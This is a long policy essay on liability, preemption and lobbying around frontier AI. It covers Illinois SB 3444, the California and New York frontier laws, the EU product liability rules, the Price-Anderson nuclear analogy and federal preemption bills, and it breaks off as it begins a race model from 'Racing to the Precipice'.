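The smaller company saves $300 million by leaving the risk in place. Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the legal term for someone too poor to pay a court's judgment. If p is the probability of harm, H its size and A the company's assets, the company's expected loss is:

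p × min(H, A)

Once the harm exceeds a company's assets, any further harm costs the company nothing. Shavell showed that a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for may take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, since most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

The effect is weaker under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the only available precaution costs $75 million and halves the risk of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Under strict liability, the smaller company would still lose its entire $10 billion if the disaster happened, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $50 million, and it skips the precaution. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution then saves it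 the whole $100 million expected loss and is worth buying. This incentive depends on a court being able to tell afterwards which precautions were reasonable, which is difficult when the technology is new.

A frontier developer with a high valuation could still be unable to pay for a catastrophe it caused. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. Most of that value reflects expected future profits, and much of it would disappear if Anthropic's model had just caused a catastrophe. Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, so victims could not collect from them the damages that the company failed to pay.

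Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay while it still had the money. But American courts usually reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and Weil's proposal would require them to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen.

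### The bill OpenAI backed in Illinois

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have removed much of the threat of liability for the largest disasters. It covered "critical harms", those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

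A developer that met SB 3444's conditions would not have been liable for such harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so the bill would have protected a developer that was merely careless. Suppose an engineer accidentally switches off the filter that blocks questions about weapons a month after a model's release, and a terrorist uses the model to make a poison that kills 200 people. The victims' families might have a good negligence case under ordinary law, but SB 3444 would probably have prevented them from recovering anything from the developer.

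To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests at release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, danger thresholds and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. The bill set no minimum standard for the precautions. A developer could also skip these steps if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

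A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements under its code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI had asked California for much the same alternatives the previous August.

The bill would have protected developers only against very large claims. If a careless developer's model helped someone poison 99 people, all of them could sue, but if it helped poison 100, none could. A developer's precautions matter most for the largest disasters, and bankruptcy already limits what its owners can lose. Both points count against the usual argument for protecting companies from enormous claims, which is that no insurer would cover them and a single one could bankrupt a useful company.

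OpenAI told WIRED that it supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. OpenAI also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, a reason that Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, also attributes to WIRED. The bill would have limited that patchwork by accepting compliance with a similar law in another state and by lapsing if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

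Anthropic opposed the bill in April, as WIRED first reported. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told Fortune that good transparency law should "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Two legal scholars criticised the bill in the same article. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that people who engage in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

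SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI, so Anthropic argued against its own narrow legal interest. It gave up little, though, because the experts Munis consulted already thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which required safety and child protection plans and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

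OpenAI changed its position in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbour in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped establish a path towards national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for an endorsement.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Under SB 3444, a developer had to publish a protocol and a report only if it wanted the protection, so without the safe harbour the bill would have imposed almost no duties. Transformer also reported that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, but it had backed a bill whose main legal effect was to protect developers from lawsuits.

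The Senate never voted on SB 3444. The bill's committee deadline was set or extended four times before it went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, still listed that as its last action in July. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261, before the legislature passed it in May (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law does not itself let people sue over harm from AI (Legal Examiner, *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*), so victims in Illinois must still rely on ordinary tort law.

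### How liability disappeared from the frontier laws

California's SB 1047 came closest to making frontier developers pay for catastrophes under a law specific to them. A version summarised by LegiPlex, a legislative database, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the law. The final text also addressed the problem Shavell described by letting a court make a developer's affiliates pay too if the developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability.

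In a July 2024 letter to legislators, Anthropic asked for major changes to California's SB 1047. It wanted the bill to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, rather than penalising inadequate precautions before any harm had happened. Courts would have used a company's safety plan to help decide whether it had been careful enough. The August amendments adopted much of this. They limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties mainly to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, which weakened enforcement before a disaster but left liability afterwards largely intact.

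OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing open-weight models if they were liable for what other people did with them. Meta's concern was reasonable, because a developer can't supervise copies running on other people's computers. But before publishing a model, the developer can test how easily someone could misuse it.

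After the governor vetoed SB 1047, its author, Scott Wiener, left liability out of SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one message announcing the new bill with the words "No liability". He also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The California Assembly's *SB 53* notes that the new bill only required developers to disclose whether they could. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the law does not give people harmed by a model any new claim against its developer.

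OpenAI's August 2025 letter to California came too late to explain that decision. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic who writes as nomadsvagabonds, reports that an Assembly committee narrowed SB 53 further after the letter, removing compulsory audits and raising the revenue threshold. OpenAI had mainly asked for a different way to comply, so the timing doesn't show that it caused those changes. Three of the largest developers had helped defeat a bill that included liability, and Wiener may have concluded that another one would fail.

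In New York, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's wording, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. The amended law dropped the ban on releasing high-risk models and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. Transformer attributes the earlier removal of audits from the bill to industry opposition but names no company.

The fines are tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. New York's highest fine, $3 million, is 0.003 per cent of the $100 billion in the hypothetical example, so a developer in New York or California has far more to fear from ordinary lawsuits than from the new laws' penalties. But the new laws may help victims in those lawsuits, because victims can compare what a developer did with what it published.

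### Safe harbours that require more than a plan

California's SB 813 began with a broader safe harbour than Illinois's SB 3444. Under the draft of March 26, 2025, a developer could defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time of the injury by a private body approved by the Attorney General. The defence covered harm of any size and excluded only intentional misconduct. Unlike SB 3444, it would have protected a reckless developer with a valid certificate.

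In return, the developer had to satisfy the certifier that it had taken "heightened care", more than Illinois would have required. The arrangement depended on the quality of the certifiers. The Attorney General could reject a certifier's plan but not change it, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill, so businesses did not all want the protection.

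The law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 has no such defence. Suppose a certified medical model gives a patient the wrong dose because its developer tested it carelessly. Under the March 2025 draft, the certificate would have ended the patient's case against the developer. Another version would have made the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the signed law, a favourable audit is only evidence, and the patient can counter it with evidence of the careless testing.

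Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client and makes a mistake. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation of the model's abilities, limits and instructions, and keep it up to date. The bill would not protect a developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud.

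The RISE Act is based on the reasoning that professionals are trained to check a model's advice and already owe their clients a duty of care. A doctor can notice an absurd dose but can't easily detect a subtle flaw that appears once in ten thousand cases, which the developer could find by testing. If the doctor acted reasonably in trusting the model, the patient might be unable to recover damages from either the doctor or the developer.

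Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act that September. It would instead make it easier to sue developers, by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal claim for defective design or inadequate warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to take away these rights, and states could adopt stronger protections. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) is a state bill with much the same structure. It would also treat a company that deploys a model as its developer if the company substantially changes the model, or if harm results from its deliberate misuse. Congress has passed neither federal bill.

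### Why Europe withdrew one liability law and kept another

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in certain cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, though the company could have rebutted this presumption.

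The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it, and formally withdrew it later that year. Several national governments had doubted that Europe needed another AI law, and the Commission had begun a campaign to simplify regulation. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament leading work on the directive, blamed pressure from industry lobbyists. The companies wanted fewer liability rules, but the governments' resistance alone could explain the withdrawal.

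Europeans kept some protection, because the EU had already adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI that runs on a company's servers. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

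The directive also covers part of the misuse problem. A company is no less liable when a third party contributed to the damage, so a developer could not escape liability merely by blaming a hacker who exploited a defect in its model. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective. Governments can no longer cap the total a company owes, as they could under the old directive.

The directive leaves large gaps, however. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A business whose network an AI agent destroys can't use the directive, and neither can someone who loses a job because a hiring model discriminates. A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered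 the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The withdrawn directive would have helped with some of the excluded claims.

### What nuclear operators gave in return for a cap

The US Congress has protected a dangerous industry from unlimited claims before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited liability for nuclear accidents after reactor manufacturers warned that they would not build power stations without a limit. The nuclear industry influenced that rule as directly as OpenAI did in Illinois, but Congress demanded much more in exchange.

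Operators of large reactors now have to buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so the total available is roughly $15.5 billion before a small surcharge. Operators' liability is capped at that point, and Congress must decide whether to provide more. After a serious accident, operators give up several legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

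The shared fund gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Operators had other reasons to do so, since another accident could have ended public support for nuclear power. The liability system was also never the only protection, because operators needed federal licences and had to pass federal inspections.

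Japan's experience shows why removing the cap would not have been enough. Its law put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability but required only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security per site. The 2011 Fukushima disaster was estimated to cost more than 20 trillion yen in total, well beyond what the operator could pay. The government lent the operator money and took control of it, and taxpayers and electricity customers had to help cover the cost.

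SB 3444 had none of the features that made the American bargain defensible. A developer would only have had to publish documents and follow its own plan until release to escape the claims completely, instead of paying up to a limit. The bill provided for no insurance, shared fund or federal inspector, and developers would have kept all their defences.

### Who gains from each design

We can also use the invented companies to show how these designs divide a loss. Suppose six developers each carry $1 billion of insurance for their own accidents and promise up to $5 billion to a shared fund. As in the nuclear scheme, no developer pays more than these amounts. One developer then carelessly causes $100 billion in damage, and the victims can prove it.

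| Design | Victims recover if the company is worth $10 billion | Victims recover if it is worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Safe harbour for a published plan | Nothing | Nothing |
| Insurance and a capped shared fund | $31 billion | $31 billion |

The fund is therefore better for victims than ordinary liability when a poorer company causes the disaster, and much worse when a rich one does. A fund without a cap would be better for victims in both cases, because they could also claim against whatever the company had left. In practice, victims would often fail to prove negligence, so a fund that pays without proof of fault is more attractive than it appears in the table.

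Ordinary liability puts the rich company at a disadvantage. It spends $400 million on the precaution to avoid $1 billion in expected losses, while its poorer competitor accepts a $100 million risk and spends nothing. A safe harbour would remove that disadvantage by letting the rich company skip the precaution too. This gives a large incumbent a commercial reason to want protection, even if it has no wish to harm start-ups. A smaller developer gains less from protection against catastrophic claims because bankruptcy already spares its owners most of the cost.

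An everyday claim can cost millions of dollars to defend even if the developer wins, and a small company may not survive long enough to win. The RISE Act would therefore help start-ups that sell tools to doctors and lawyers, though the injured client would bear the cost. SB 3444 would have helped start-ups less, because few of them train frontier models.

Compulsory insurance favors richer companies. A rich company could easily afford the premium, but a $5 billion promise to a shared fund would commit half the value of a company worth $10 billion. A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by basing contributions on revenue or on the danger of each company's models. The scheme would also need willing insurers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some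 policies. If private insurers won't cover the largest losses, a compulsory scheme would need a government guarantee, and taxpayers would carry part of the risk.

Congress capped nuclear liability because companies said they would not build reactors without a cap. Frontier AI developers have a weaker case for a similar cap, since they have raised hundreds of billions of dollars and kept releasing models under ordinary liability law.

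## Choosing between state, federal and European rule-makers

The Illinois Senate never voted on the liability shield that OpenAI had backed, but a company that fails in one legislature can try to get another to decide. Suppose California is ready to require audits, while Congress would accept nothing stricter than a published safety plan. A company that persuades Congress to override state rules avoids the audits without having to argue against them. If Congress overrides state rules without setting its own, the company avoids the safety plan too.

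Preemption is the most direct way to change who makes the rules. A company can also persuade states to copy a law it finds acceptable, sue a state over a law it dislikes, or get a law's start date postponed. Developers and their trade associations have tried all of these since 2025.

### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

In its March 2025 proposals for President Trump's AI action plan, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. It argued that state laws risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). House Republicans then put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because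 Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, voted with the majority once the measure was bound to fail.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | None for 10 years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits; loss of some broadband money | Signed, but can't repeal a state law |
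| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | One "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed it |
| June 4, 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on laws about developing models | Sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) | No new state duties in three areas, with no end date | Not passed |
| October 16, 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Overrides state rules in the same three areas | Anthropic promised changes |
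| November 19, 2026 | Trahan's outline of a new FRONTIER Act | Only weaker state laws give way | Full text still unavailable on November 29 |

Republicans tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence bill, and failed. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked draft of the order Trump was preparing at the time. It blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", close to what David Sacks had written about Anthropic a month earlier. The draft also gave Sacks a part in deciding whether a federal disclosure standard should replace the state ones.

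The administration has also looked for existing federal laws that might override state ones. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

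The June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would have let states regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the freeze to override a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. The office also wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the bill did not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them.

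If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they would be 64 times larger by the end of a three-year freeze. On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the freeze (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). They warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state laws. Their fear was reasonable because development and use are hard to separate. If a state required chatbot companies to test whether their products encouraged self-harm, a company could argue that the requirement regulated development. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged that its preemption made it "net-negative as written".

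### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

The July bill is narrower than the June draft. Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, including ordinary tort law, and their rules on companies that use AI, child protection and state purchasing.

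The meaning of "new" is unclear. It could cover only duties that a state adds after the bill becomes law, which would leave California's SB 53 unaffected, or it could cover any duty that federal law doesn't already impose. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office supports the broader reading, since it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

The June freeze and its federal disclosure and audit duties would have ended after three years. Section 9(b) has no end date, so states could recover their powers only if Congress voted to return them. The bill also gives the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans, and Section 9 does not keep state laws in force during that time.

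The bill's clause on incident reports would block state requirements for more developers than its federal reporting duty would cover. The clause would prevent states from requiring reports about any "AI model", and the bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns one. The federal duty would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a thief copied a dangerous model trained with half that amount, the bill would not require a report, and a state might be unable to require one either. A court could read the clause more narrowly because its heading mentions only frontier AI. As the bill is written, this gap helps companies below the threshold, including new entrants, more than the leaders.

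States would still help enforce the federal rules. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defended a similar arrangement in the June draft, arguing that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure". A president friendly to the developers could not stop enforcement alone, but states could no longer strengthen the rules they enforced.

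Trahan's November outline would change that by letting state laws stand if they are more protective than federal law. Courts would then have to decide which laws are more protective, which won't always be obvious. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report any serious incident, and a state gave them 24 hours but covered only incidents that injured someone. The state law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents.

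### Anthropic's conditions for preemption

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (Rozen, 2026). Four months later, Anthropic's own draft bill would have overridden state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", though this is true only if the draft was not a strong law.

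Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave more detailed conditions for preemption in the statement that thezvi reproduced. He wanted it to be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and said that in exchange the country should get a policy generally stronger and broader than states could achieve separately. He thought common federal standards made sense for disclosing test results and reporting incidents. States would keep their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability, and ambiguous wording would be read in the states' favour. Cimino promised to make clearer that states also have a role in setting standards for evaluators.

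The October draft meets some of these conditions. It would require audits nationwide, whereas Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires them. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not write standards for them. California, by contrast, will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* finds that the draft has stronger preemption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. On audits at least, Anthropic was asking states to give up more than they would get in return.

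Cimino made the practical argument that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. The midterm elections weakened this argument, but a bill that needs 60 votes in the new Senate will still need at least four from Republicans, as well as Trump's signature.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI turned to the states when Congress failed to act. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls the strategy "reverse federalism". He told Politico in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that Lehane modelled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry,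 partly because the laws did not let people sue.

Bordelon also reports that the California and New York laws largely reflect OpenAI's preferred policies and followed "substantial input" from its lobbyists. This helps explain why New York replaced its bill with text like California's, since OpenAI was trying to make state laws match and had a clear reason to ask for the change. It doesn't show that Governor Hochul made the change for OpenAI. By Lehane's own account, he thought these Democratic states were going to regulate anyway, and the only question was how.

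In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says states should copy rules requiring published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that further additions could lead to "policy creep", and says states should not make national security decisions or carry out highly technical reviews. A model law of this kind therefore discourages stricter rules as well as weaker ones, because a state that added a licensing requirement or a new right to sue would depart from the standard.

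OpenAI has accepted a higher standard, though. Politico reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before over his work on California's law, was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed the two California bills on auditing, as well as one on child safety and one on biological threats, according to Forkast.

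OpenAI's federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, still ends in preemption. It asks Congress to build a federal law on the requirements the three states share and then override state laws on the same risks, so the states could no longer add their own requirements. The federal AI testing centre would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

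OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has meanwhile helped fund Leading the Future's campaign for preemption. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) argues that these positions are compatible because "who holds the pen" stays the same. That explains why someone at OpenAI might want both campaigns to succeed, but the campaigns ask for different laws. The blueprint calls for compulsory audits and opposes blanket protection from liability. Leading the Future, which OpenAI says is independent of the company, campaigned against the sponsor of the RAISE Act, a law OpenAI says it supported. Whatever the intention, OpenAI is well placed for both outcomes. If Congress overrides the states with a weak law, the company has fewer duties, and if Congress does nothing, it faces state laws it already knows how to follow.

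### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helped make decisions such as whom to hire. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

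The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it once. A lawsuit can also lead a state to weaken its law before a court rules, because the state has to pay to defend the law and legislators may prefer a weaker one that nobody challenges to a stronger one they might lose.

Utah's HB 286 was a frontier AI bill that closely resembled California's law, with the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It would also have required child protection plans for large chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill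 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

A letter from a Republican White House carries weight in a Republican legislature, but this one had limited effect on voters. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in June's Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia told a panel in December he would reintroduce the bill. Section 9(b) would probably void the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports, but not those for child protection plans. Nothing in the public record shows that a developer asked for the White House letter.

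Industry had less success in Connecticut. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the state's SB 5 at a hearing on March 4. On May 7 it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed it. A federal law could still override at least some of the state law.

### Europe's longer deadlines

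European companies had no higher government to appeal to, so they asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The Commission ruled out a pause that week, but in November its Digital Omnibus package included a proposed pause for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

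The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The companies had asked for a 24-month delay and got 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. The Commission had its own reason to agree to a delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

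If compliance costs a company $20 million a year, a 16-month delay saves it about $27 million and gives it more time to argue for weaker rules. Most of the benefit went to companies that build or use AI for sensitive decisions. The duties for general-purpose models had started on time in August 2025, so Mistral got no relief from the rules on its own models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gained mainly through their customers, who could put off the cost of using AI in regulated work.

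### Whether a patchwork hurts small companies

The usual argument for preemption is that 50 sets of rules cost much more to follow than one, and that small companies can least afford them. Lehane says a patchwork diverts resources "especially at start-ups and small companies". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the same panel as Fiefia that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

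The cost of complying with several states' laws depends on how much work a company can reuse. Suppose the first state's frontier law costs a large developer $20 million a year. If nine more states pass unrelated laws that are equally expensive, the total is $200 million a year. If they instead copy the first law, and each requires only $1 million a year in extra filing and legal advice, the total is $29 million. In both cases, assume every state exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

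| Annual revenue | One law | Ten copied laws | Ten unrelated laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% of revenue | 4.8% | 33% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

Widely differing state laws would badly hurt a developer that had just crossed the revenue threshold, but states can largely avoid this without Congress by copying the same law. Most start-ups would have no duties in either case, because few train a frontier model, and the small companies that do have only some lighter duties. Rep. Obernolte's office announced that the FRONTIER Act would spare start-ups too. If so, replacing similar state laws with it would save them very little.

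The existing frontier laws are more alike than different. A developer that reports every incident to both New York and California within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, so the strictest state in effect sets the national deadline. Companies may reasonably object that New Yorkers did not elect their legislators to make rules for Texas, but that objection is separate from the complaint about the cost of complying with 50 state laws.

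Schruers has a stronger case outside frontier safety. He pointed to laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, and to the risk that states will define AI products differently. Such laws can apply to small companies and can conflict. But Section 9(b) wouldn't remove the conflict over age checks, because the bill expressly lets states keep rules on age verification. Many of the laws that burden small companies most would stay in force, while the ones it would override burden them least.

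CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the estimated saving therefore comes from a prediction of economic growth that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

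Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of national income, so raising $561 billion in revenue would take roughly $3.3 trillion in extra income over the decade, a little under 1 per cent of everything the country is likely to produce. State laws would have to slow the use of AI across the whole economy to reduce income by that much, and requiring safety plans and incident reports from a few frontier developers could hardly do that. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. Even if the estimate were right about overriding all of them, it would be a poor guide to the value of Section 9(b), which would leave most of them in force. A full comparison would also have to subtract the harm that the state laws prevent.

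The industry's response to Trahan's floor would show how much it minds rules differing from state to state. Full preemption gives developers one set of rules however weak the federal law is, while a floor gives them something close to one set only if the federal law is strict enough that few states want more. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Schruers told the same panel that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". A company that agreed with him could accept the floor and ask for a strong federal law, but one that mainly wanted lighter rules would oppose both.

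## What models of an AI race assume about rules

Developers who dislike a rule have tried to soften it, delay it or move the decision to another legislature. Most mathematical models of an AI race leave out these options. Researchers use these models to work out which conditions or policies would make a disaster less likely. Their predictions may be wrong if real developers can change a policy that the model holds constant.

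### A race without a regulator

Much of this research builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a careless team can beat a more capable one. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

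A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, μ is 1.5, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Both teams choose a safety level of 0.75. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.75 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would now be 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which costs it 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel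 out, so neither team moves, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is:

s = μ / (e × n)

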